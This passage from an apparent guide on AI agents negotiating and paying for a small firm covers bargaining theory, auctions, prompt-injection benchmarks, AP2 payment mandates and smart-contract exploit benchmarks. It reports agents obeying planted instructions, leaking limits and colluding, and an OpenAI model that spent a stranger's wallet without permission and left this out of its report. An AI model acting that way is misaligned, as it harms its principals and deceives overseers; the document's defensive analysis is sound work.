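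The theorem doesn't apply if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values don't overlap. If everyone knows that the buyer would pay at least $2,500 and the seller would accept $2,400, a price of $2,450 always works. The theorem can also fail if only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so both would accept a price of 2 whenever a trade is worthwhile.

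### Three rules compared

In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for $1,000, the gains from trade are as follows:

| Rule | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | 50% | 1/6, or $167 | 100% |
| Split the difference | 28% | 9/64, or $141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $500 | 25% | 1/8, or $125 | 75% |

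The buyer's value exceeds the seller's half the time, by an average of 1/3, so the maximum expected gain from trade is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. Achieving it would require a subsidy of the same size.

Under *split the difference*, each side submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Honesty doesn't pay here, because a buyer that bids lower also lowers the price. In an equilibrium found by Chatterjee and Samuelson, the seller asks ⅔v₁ + ¼ and the buyer bids ⅔v₂ + 1/12. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The difference d between the values has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is

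∫ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

with the integral running from 1/4 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary way of bargaining yields more in this example without a subsidy.

With a fixed price of 1/2, trade happens only if the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it. The chance of this is 1/4, and the average gain when they trade is 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8.

Splitting the difference produces a larger total, but it can be worse for an honest agent. Suppose the good is worth $800 to the small firm and $200 to the competitor, and B follows the equilibrium strategy and asks $383. A pays $592 if it bids its true value, but only $500 if it also follows the equilibrium strategy and bids $617.

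Averaged over all possible values, an honest buyer gains about $52 against a seller that asks the equilibrium price, or its own value if that is higher, while the seller gains about $107. If both play the equilibrium, each gains $70. Under the fixed price, each gains $62.50 whether or not it understands strategy. An agent that can't shade its bids well therefore does better with the fixed price, even though more trades that would benefit both sides fail.

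*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested language models on a version of split the difference. Two agents had up to six rounds to submit prices and exchange messages. Each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained with a copy of itself over cheap household goods. When only one side knew the other's limit, the uninformed side won 58% to 70% of the available gain. In about two thirds of these trials, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's true limit, while the informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more. The informed agents often misled their counterparts about their own limits, but this didn't get them better prices.

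Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. It became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the total gain fell.

None of this bargaining was necessary. For example, the seller's minimum for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was always between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited both sides every time.

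### A price neither side can change

Economists call a fixed price of this kind a *posted price*. Someone sets it in advance, and the trade happens if both sides accept. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) showed that posted prices are essentially the only rules for one buyer and one seller under which each has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the other does. Roughly, a buyer whose report could lower the price would understate its value, and a seller whose report could raise the price would overstate its own, so under such a rule neither report can affect the price.

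Combining several goods in one deal doesn't get around this. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves a similar result for a buyer and seller who trade several goods, as A and B do with the dataset and the updates. The result covers rules that use no randomness, never leave either side worse off and need no outside money.

Posted prices also work when traders differ in strategic ability. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) replaces the perfectly rational traders of the 1983 theorem with traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead. If nobody can observe that number for each trader, only posted prices, possibly drawn at random, still give every trader a reason to be honest. A is in this position because it can't tell how sophisticated B is.

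This safety means losing some worthwhile trades. If A's limit were $2,900 and B would accept $2,000, a price fixed at $3,000 would prevent a trade worth $900 to the two companies together. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a well-chosen fixed price gives up at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many papers have established that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

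The price must also be final. If B can offer $2,800 after A refuses $3,000, A has a reason to refuse prices it would otherwise accept, and they are bargaining again. Bold opening offers, measured concessions and patience don't help against a price that can't change. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found that these tactics were associated with the best results in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations where agents could bargain freely.

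### Who sets the price?

If the competitor sets the price, A's choice is still simple, but the competitor takes most of the gain. In the standard example, a seller earns the most by asking for a price halfway between its own value and $1,000, so it asks $600 for a good it values at $200. The average total gain is $125, the same as with a fixed price of $500, but the seller now gets $83 and the buyer $42, instead of $62.50 each.

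If A and B negotiate the fixed price, bargaining skill matters as much as before. Drawing the price at random between $0 and $1,000 would prevent this, but it would reduce the average total gain to $83. The two companies would do better to take the price from a source neither controls, such as the average price in recent sales of similar data. They need to agree on the source before either agent can choose the average that suits it.

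A seller's pricing matters less when buyers compete. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), people and language models acted as sellers in second-price auctions and set the lowest price they would accept. The models generally chose lower minimums than people, yet they earned at least as much, because their items sold more often and bidders pushed up the price.

### Who runs the rules?

The organiser of a second-price auction can overcharge the winner, just as the dishonest auction contract on Zoe can. A sees only its own bid of $4,000 and the price, so it can't tell whether the organiser has invented a second-highest bid of $3,999. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

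They call an auction *credible* if the organiser does best by following the rules, given that it will only cheat in ways no single bidder can detect. Their main result is a trilemma. An auction that earns the seller as much as possible can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

- It is credible.
- It is strategy-proof.
- Each bidder acts only once, without seeing what others have done.

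The result assumes that bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, that only winners pay, and that the organiser talks to each bidder privately.

Unlike a second-price auction, a first-price auction is credible, because the winner can see that it paid its own bid, but it rewards skill at bidding below one's value. An ascending auction is both credible and strategy-proof. Its organiser can invent bids, but each fake bid might make a real bidder leave. It takes many steps, but that matters little to programs that can exchange hundreds of messages in a few seconds. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) found in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that if only the seller knows its own costs, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, while an ascending auction still works.

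Posted prices have the same problem if an intermediary passes them on. In another of Akbarpour and Li's examples, an intermediary quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference. The seller can prevent this by signing the price so the buyer's agent can check it.

A marketplace may also choose rules that favour itself without cheating anyone. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable rule for a broker in the standard example. The broker arranges a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $500. It charges the buyer the seller's value plus $500 and pays the seller the buyer's value minus $500. Both traders do best by being honest, but the average total gain falls to $83, and the broker takes half of it. The small firm should therefore check a marketplace's fees, as well as whether its rule is strategy-proof, before joining.

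Public code on a contract host lets A confirm that the program charges the second-highest bid. But the program can't detect whether that bid came from a real customer or from another agent working for the competitor. If the competitor can see A's bid before the auction closes, it can enter a false bid of $3,999.

Cryptographic commitments prevent a seller from seeing the real bids before entering a false one. Each bidder first publishes a hash of its bid combined with a random number, which fixes the bid without revealing it. After the deadline, the bidders reveal their bids and random numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes. A false bid chosen without knowing the others acts only as a hidden minimum price, and the seller loses the sale if nobody beats it.

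The seller could still commit to false bids of $3,000, $3,500 and $3,900 under three names and reveal only the most useful one. A deposit that bidders forfeit if they don't reveal their bids makes this expensive. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) proved in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* that an auction with commitments can be credible, strategy-proof and as profitable as possible in two rounds. Their proof requires bidders' values to follow a distribution in which very high values are rare enough. For a somewhat wider class of distributions, the auction is only approximately credible, and for some others the method fails.

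Honest bidding in such an auction reveals A's limit, which the competitor could use in the next deal. Sharma's draft allows bidding inside a trusted execution environment, which could keep the winning bid secret and publish only the price.

### Colluding and using several identities

A strategy-proof rule protects A from a single bidder that misstates its value, but several bidders can still collude. Suppose A is buying from one of three sellers. B would accept $2,000, and the other two would accept $2,600 and $3,400. If B persuades the $2,600 seller to stay out, the next-lowest bid, which sets the price B is paid, rises from $2,600 to $3,400. A can limit this increase by announcing a maximum price.

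Language models can collude with little encouragement. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), selling agents colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to earn more increased it. Mixing different models didn't always make collusion less likely. Blocking messages may not prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate.

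A principal with many agents can also collude with itself by bidding under several names. Extra bids gain a buyer nothing in a second-price auction for a single item, but they can when several items are for sale. The standard extension of the second-price rule charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Suppose the small firm would pay $1,000 for two datasets together and nothing for either alone, while a rival would pay $800 for the pair. If both bid honestly, the small firm wins. But if the rival uses two names and bids $800 for one dataset under each, it wins both and pays only $200 for each.

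The two false bids of $800 each total $1,600 and beat the small firm's bid of $1,000. If either false bid were removed, the small firm would win. Each false name therefore pays $1,000 minus the other name's $800, or $200, and the rival gets both datasets for $400. Sharma's draft rules out auctioning several tasks at once for this reason.

A trader with several identities can also distort a posted price. If the price is the average of recent sales, the competitor could raise it by selling data to its own agents at high prices. The small firm should count only sales in which someone has confirmed that the buyer and seller are separate companies.

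### Changing what the agent thinks a thing is worth

Honest bidding is safe only if A knows what the goods are worth to its principal. When the value is uncertain and similar for every buyer, the bidder that overestimates it most tends to win and overpay, a problem called the *winner's curse*. An agent can protect itself by bidding below its estimate, but this takes skill. In the auctions run by Shah, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's error in second-price auctions was 0.2% when each bidder knew its own value and 14.8% when they all had to estimate a common one.

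B can create the same problem with only one buyer. Suppose the dataset is worth $2,500 to the small firm, but B's description convinces A that it is worth $4,000. At a posted price of $3,000, A accepts and the firm loses $500. Accepting was A's best strategy given the value it believed, so no pricing rule would have prevented the mistake. The small firm can reduce this risk by having someone else estimate the value from independent evidence and set A's limit before A reads anything from B.

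## What if the counterparty manipulates the agent?

An escrow exchange and a strategy-proof price protect the small firm only while A acts in the firm's interest. B can try to change that through its messages, which A has to read to negotiate.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its principal's instructions and its counterparty's messages as one sequence of text. Developers can label who wrote each part and train the model to obey only its principal, but the training doesn't always work. B can also use ordinary persuasion, such as inventing credentials, making the deal seem urgent or making other sellers seem dangerous.

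*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) counts any behaviour that reliably leaves the other agent worse off as an attack. Some of its hostile agents planted instructions, while others relied on urgency, claims about procedure and plausible-sounding constraints. A filter that looks only for planted instructions would miss tactics such as an invented deadline.

### Microsoft's simulated market

Researchers at Microsoft built a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other AI agents sold for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, used invented restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The customer's gain was

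V × F − P

where V is the value of a suitable order, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V was twice the average price of the items, so an agent that bought the wrong thing lost the customer the whole price.

In one experiment, some businesses tried to manipulate agents by putting fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or a weaker or stronger prompt injection in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

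A business could also exploit every model without lying, because the agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when hiring contractors it still picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, always took the first proposal in some conditions. A seller could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

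When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options contact more businesses that are unsuitable and then accept a poor early proposal.

The small firm can deal with this bias without a better model. An ordinary program can collect proposals until a deadline, discard any that lack a required item, and show A the rest in order of price, so that B gains nothing by answering first.

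### Tests with hostile traders

A model that resists manipulation in one test may not resist it in another. Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked a shopping agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that had held up fairly well in Microsoft's market. Instructions hidden in the material the agent read changed its ranking of products in every trial. Instructions typed directly to the agent exposed data from other accounts in 20% of cases.

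*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as negotiators for a person, with 1,435 scenarios each. Depending on the model, the agents:

- obeyed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of the cases where they received one
- gave away the requested fact or limit in 2% to 56% of the cases where the counterparty used a pretext to ask for it
- went beyond their principal's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations
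- told the counterparty that limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations

The best model, Gemma 4 26B, represented its principal faithfully in 75% of scenarios. A simple rule-based agent did so in 92%. It used only the observable state of the negotiation, so clever wording could do little to influence it. Rules written for a benchmark may suit its scenarios unusually well, but the result shows that most of the scenarios were solvable.

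A counterparty can manipulate an agent through pressure alone, without planting instructions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buying agents against sellers that begged, insulted them or refused to budge. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing in one of these tests, even on its high reasoning setting. An agent trained to negotiate made a profit against all three, and against the insulting seller it gained more than three times as much as the best general-purpose model.

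*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied outright fraud in simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each. In each market, the 20 agents being tested were told to exploit the others for a week. The other 80 ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the market. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals the tested agents agreed to as sellers went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. Under the hostile instructions, this rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4 sellers. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from selling items they didn't have.

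A deal counted as complete once both agents confirmed it. Buyers confirmed purchases of goods that didn't exist, partly because the market's rules didn't let them inspect shipped goods first. An escrow service that relied on those confirmations would have paid the sellers.

Newer models seem to resist crude tricks better, as the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o suggests, but recent models still lost money to pressure and fraud in the 2026 tests. B's model will improve too. The small firm therefore shouldn't stake more on A's resistance than it can afford to lose.

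### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that has authority from one party and uses it for another. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Customers could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

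The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when Tymshare let the compiler write to the whole directory. The compiler then had one authority from Tymshare and another from the customer, and it couldn't specify which one it was using. Checking for forbidden file names wouldn't have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

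Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to supply a reference to the output file, not just its name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no reference to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and object capabilities are fundamentally different, so the change is more than notational.

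Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the same remedy to AI agents. The security company expects many of them to become confused deputies. A could easily become one, because the small firm gives it the authority to pay and B writes the messages that influence when it pays.

The compiler never needed to write to the billing file, so removing that access solved the problem. But A needs to be able to pay B, so limiting its authority reduces how much A can lose but can't prevent every bad payment.

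### A fixed worst case

Suppose the small firm has $80,000 in the bank, and A is buying only the dataset for now, at the agreed price of $2,000. B's documentation contains a planted instruction, and A obeys it. The loss depends on what the firm gave A:

| What A has | The most it can lose |
|---|---|
| Access to the bank account | $80,000 |
| Access to the account and an instruction to spend no more than $2,000 | $80,000 |
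| A purse holding $2,000 | $2,000 |
| A purse holding $2,000 that can pay only into the escrow exchange | $2,000, but B must hand over a licence |

The second row is no safer than the first, because B's text can override an instruction. With a purse, a $50,000 payment fails even if B persuades A to send it, because B's text can't add money to the purse. If the software that enforces the limit has no flaw, the firm can work out its worst loss before the negotiation starts, without knowing how clever B is.

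The fourth row also stops A from paying B for nothing, though the licence may still be for forged records.

The cap applies to everything A can spend, not just one purse. If the firm runs ten such negotiations at once, ten manipulated agents could lose $20,000. If a program refills A's purse with $2,000 every morning and nobody checks for a week, A could lose $14,000. A should not be able to trigger a refill.

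A could also commit the firm to debts or reveal its secrets, and a purse doesn't prevent either. If A can sign contracts, B might get it to accept a five-year subscription for $50,000, and the firm would still owe the money even if the purse were empty. The firm should therefore withhold the power to sign anything beyond this purchase, as well as any customer list or password that the purchase doesn't require.

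### Keeping the rival's words away from the money

The small firm can also separate the software that reads B's messages from the software that pays. The language model reads the messages and fills in a form with the price, the item and the delivery date. An ordinary program checks the form against limits the firm set earlier, and only that program has access to the purse. The form has no field for the recipient, because the firm has already entered the competitor's account. If B plants an instruction to pay a different account, the model can't change where the payment goes.

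B can still influence what goes into the form. It might get the model to enter $1,900 when $1,500 would have been enough, or to describe old records as new. The program can reject a price above the limit, but it can't check whether a permitted price is good or a description is true.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a similar division. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and it treats every language model in a transaction, including the buyer's own, as a possible attacker. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, ordinary code must perform all required checks, and the screen where the user approves a purchase must not use a language model.

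### What an AP2 mandate records

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The protocol authorises purchases through *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. When the user is away, a purchase goes through five steps:

1. The agent drafts limits for the purchase. The user reads them on the approval screen and signs them, which creates *open* mandates that only this agent can use.
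2. The agent puts together an order with the seller, and the seller signs it.
3. The agent signs *closed* mandates for that exact order.
4. The seller checks the order against the checkout mandate. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks the payment mandate.
5. If both checks succeed, the payment goes through and the agent gets signed receipts.

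The small firm could sign mandates that let A buy one dataset licence from the competitor by Friday for at most $2,000. For the updates, it could allow one payment a month, up to three payments and $1,000 in total.

These limits hold even if B completely controls what A writes. A can't exceed the budget or pay a company that isn't on the list. Someone who steals a signed mandate can't attach it to a different order, because the closed mandate contains a hash of the original order. If a verifier doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the check as failed.

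The checks protect the money better than they protect the choice of goods. The wallet provider checks the amount and the recipient, but the seller checks the items, and here the seller is a competitor that could dishonestly skip that check. The firm could prove this afterwards by comparing the signed order with the checkout mandate, but by then it would have paid.

### The wrong purchase within the limits

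The competitor can also cheat without breaking any limit. A mandate identifies an item by a code and a title, which usually come from the seller's catalogue. If the competitor supplies forged records under the correct code, the order still matches the mandate and every signature is valid. The mandate may hurt the small firm in a dispute, because it proves that the firm authorised the purchase. AP2 specifies how to verify such evidence but not how to use it to settle a dispute.

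In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system. No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker can manipulate the catalogue, tools or messages an agent relies on before anything is signed. The agent then produces a valid signature for a purchase its user didn't want, so the attacker doesn't have to forge a mandate.

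The open mandate is itself a weak point because A drafts it. If A reads B's messages first, B may influence the limits A proposes. The small firm should have A draft the limits before contacting B, or write them itself.

A user's limits can also get lost between systems. In an article on Fortune's website, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the user approves and the other companies can check before they act. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep records of their actions but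 would not expressly require records that connect all three companies.

### Asking a person first

A person at the small firm could approve each purchase before A pays. AP2 supports this with a mode in which the user sees the final order and signs it directly. A seller that isn't sure an order fits the user's limits can also send it back for approval.

Human approval would have stopped the purchase of the shirt. It also catches an unfamiliar recipient, an item nobody wanted, or a price far above what the firm expected. It is much less useful against forged records, which may look as genuine to the person approving the purchase as they did to A.

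The person also needs accurate information. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, one model asked its principal in up to 27% of negotiations to approve an amount that the counterparty hadn't offered. The rate was at most 7% for every other model. The approval screen should therefore show the offer that B signed, not A's account of it.

The main drawback of human approval is time. At five minutes each, 1,000 small purchases a day would take 83 hours to approve. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma for agents whose actions nobody can trace to a responsible person: either someone confirms every step, which reduces the agent to a tool, or the owner accepts the risk of abuse.

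The small firm can reserve approval for large trades. Let c be the cost of an approval, p the chance that B has manipulated the trade, d the chance that the person notices, and L the loss if nobody does. Approval is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose each approval costs $5 of someone's time, B manipulates 1% of trades, and the person notices half of those. Approval then pays for itself on trades above $1,000, such as the $2,000 dataset. If B deceives well enough that the person notices only a tenth of the manipulated trades, the threshold rises to $5,000. Approval then costs more than it saves on the dataset, so the firm has to rely on the limit on what A can spend.

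A can also miss a good deal by delaying, and B can exploit this by setting a deadline too short for anyone to respond. A should have a fixed rule of letting such offers expire.

B might also split a large purchase into smaller ones to avoid review. If the threshold is $1,000, A could pay B $3,000 in four payments of $750 without anyone reviewing them. The firm should apply the threshold to the total that A spends with each counterparty, and treat companies with the same owner as one counterparty.

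## Can a stronger agent break the escrow itself?

To take A's money, B can attack the escrow program instead of deceiving A. If B knows of a flaw in the program, it can agree to a fair price, wait for A's deposit, and withdraw the money without delivering anything. A has to read the program's code before joining, so the code is often public, and B can study it for as long as it likes.

### SCONE-bench

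In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which tests how well AI agents can steal from 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour per attempt to take money from a copy of each contract on a simulated blockchain. With eight attempts each, ten models together succeeded against 207 contracts, or 51%, and took simulated funds worth $550.1 million.

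Accounts of many of these attacks were online before the models' training data ended, so the models may have remembered some of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers hacked after that date. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of them (56%), in exploits worth up to $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier had broken only 2%. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the dollar total, so it is a poor guide to a typical contract.

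Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already used. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each examine 2,849 recent contracts that nobody was known to have broken, again in simulation. Both found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made a profit of $218. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker used one of the flaws and took about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues had found no way to contact that contract's developer.

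B doesn't need to search thousands of contracts, because it only has to examine the ones it signs. GPT-5's average cost per contract was $1.22. If the contract holds A's $2,000 and is as likely to have a usable flaw as the ones in the scan, examining it is worth

2/2,849 × $2,000 ≈ $1.40

to B on average. Even a 2025 model would therefore earn B a few cents each time it checked a contract for flaws before honouring it. The scan covered contracts that issue tokens, and a simple escrow program may be safer. But attacks are also getting cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens a model needed for a successful attack fell by 70%.

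### EVMbench and its critics

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a second benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit serious flaws from 40 audits. TechInformed reported that at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the exploit tasks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives scores of 71.0% and 33.3%, and lists 117 flaws instead of the original 120.

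The exploit tasks cover only a selection of those flaws, and the simulated blockchain is simpler than a real one. OpenAI also acknowledges that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the benchmark and may be harder to exploit.

Auditors also objected that the models may have seen the answers, since about 36 of the 40 sets of code date from before August 2025, and that some of the answers are wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed only the most recent part of the benchmark and found that four of its "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice. Two were in contracts for streams of payments, which agents are likely to use.

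In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) addressed the first objection by collecting 22 real thefts that happened after all the models they tested were released. Five agents had up to six hours to reproduce each theft on a copy of the blockchain. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, even though the agent best at finding flaws had identified the right one in 13 of 20 cases. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, and some gave up after several failed transactions.

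SCONE-bench also included contracts the models hadn't seen, and the three best models broke more than half of them. The results may differ because the agents had different amounts of help. Xiao and colleagues gave each model eight attempts, a large starting balance and a summary of what the target held. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and their agents had to gather that information and prepare the attack funds themselves. In EVMbench, hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. B may therefore be much more dangerous if a skilled person at the competitor works with it.

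Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, while OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, the security company where Peng was an intern, sell auditing expertise. But the 110 failures are real results, and the main reason to discount them is their age, since Peng and colleagues finished testing on 8 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a different cybersecurity benchmark. That score doesn't show how Astra would do against smart contracts, but the small firm shouldn't count on B finding a flaw and then failing to exploit it.

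### How thieves took the money in 2026

Attackers steal most of the money in other ways. According to Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, two well-known kinds of attack on contracts caused nearly 19% of losses in decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts) in 2022 and less than 1% in 2025. Exchanges, which hold customers' money and the keys to it, lost over $1.6 billion in 2025 to failures in their infrastructure. Attackers took most of that in one theft from the exchange Bybit, by tricking the people who jointly approve its transfers.

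The pattern continued in 2026. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* cites Immunefi's figure of about $972 million in losses for the first half of the year, with a record number of attacks. Faulty contracts still caused some of the losses, but the largest increasingly came from infrastructure failures, stolen keys, badly configured links between blockchains, and weak control over privileged accounts.

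On 29 October 2026, thieves took more than six times that half-year total from the exchange Binance. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. On Ethereum, the thieves submitted valid signed authorisations that let a Binance wallet run their code, then emptied it. Other Binance wallets appeared to send money through ordinary signed transfers. According to Binance's own investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its AI tools.

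An escrow service has the same weakness if its administrator can change the program or move deposits. B could then attack by deceiving an employee, which takes skill at persuasion rather than at finding flaws in code. Before depositing anything, A should find out whether anyone has these powers and how far they extend. A contract with no administrator removes this risk, but then nobody can repair a flaw in it.

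The platform an escrow runs on can also fail. According to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026), a flaw in the network's software let hackers create tokens without depositing the bitcoin that was supposed to back them. They exchanged the tokens for $320 million of other people's bitcoin, nearly everything the network held. They called themselves "whitehats", the term for hackers who break in to expose a flaw, and returned 85%, but they still had $47 million three days after the theft.

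### A theft nobody ordered

An agent may also take money without its principal telling it to. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) describes a case from 26 June. An internal OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading application and needed to put a contract on a test network. The task allowed this but supplied no money for the fee. After failing to get free test currency, the model gained access to a stranger's wallet and paid the fee from it.

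In its reasoning, the model considered the question of permission but dismissed it because test currency is worthless. Kovacs (2026) adds in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that the model left the spending out of its report. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later. According to The Hacker News, the company concluded that a model can decide that spending someone's money is harmless and then spend it without the owner's permission.

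One incident with worthless currency can't show how often this happens, but it does weaken an assumption behind bonds and lawsuits that a potential cheater will weigh the penalty first. The competitor might tell B only to get its payment released by Friday, and B might use a flaw in the escrow to meet the deadline. The competitor's good reputation would then offer little protection. A could do the same to the competitor, and the small firm might have to answer for it.

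### What a proof covers

A short contract gives B fewer places to look for flaws and suits *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A proof covers every sequence of messages the contract might receive, while tests cover only some.

For a swap of $2,000 for a licence, the small firm would want a proof of at least two properties:

- **No wrong payment.** The contract pays B only if A gets the licence, and gives A the licence only if B gets the $2,000.
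- **No trapped money.** By a stated deadline, the contract has either completed the swap or returned both deposits.

Zoe's offer safety is similar to the first property, but Zoe checks each proposed payout while the contract runs instead of proving in advance that every payout will be acceptable.

A proof is especially useful against a stronger counterparty because it rules out even attacks the defender hasn't thought of. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, B can't break a proven property, however good B is at finding flaws. B has to look for a property nobody proved or a false assumption.

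It is easy to forget that an escrow program must keep working as well as avoid wrong payments. A program that never pays anyone makes no wrong payments, but it is useless as an escrow. In 2019, a programmer found a one-line mistake in a contract for Edgeware, a blockchain project, that would have let anyone block new deposits at almost no cost. The mistake didn't let anyone steal deposits, so a proof that covered only theft would have missed it.

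The assumptions are harder to deal with because they concern systems outside the contract. Two examples come from Softstack's *July 2026 Protocol Recap* (2026). The trading platform Ostium lost about $23.8 million after someone compromised the price reports it received from outside its blockchain, and a new version of the compiler for Solidity, a common language for smart contracts, fixed errors of medium severity. With the thefts from Liquid Network and Binance, they show how each assumption can fail:

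| What a proof of the contract's code assumes | How it failed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The tokens in escrow have real assets behind them | Hackers created unbacked tokens on Liquid Network |
| Data from outside the blockchain is correct | Someone compromised Ostium's price reports |
| Only the rightful owner can authorise a payment | Thieves submitted valid authorisations at Binance |
| The compiler translates the code correctly | Solidity's compiler needed a correction |

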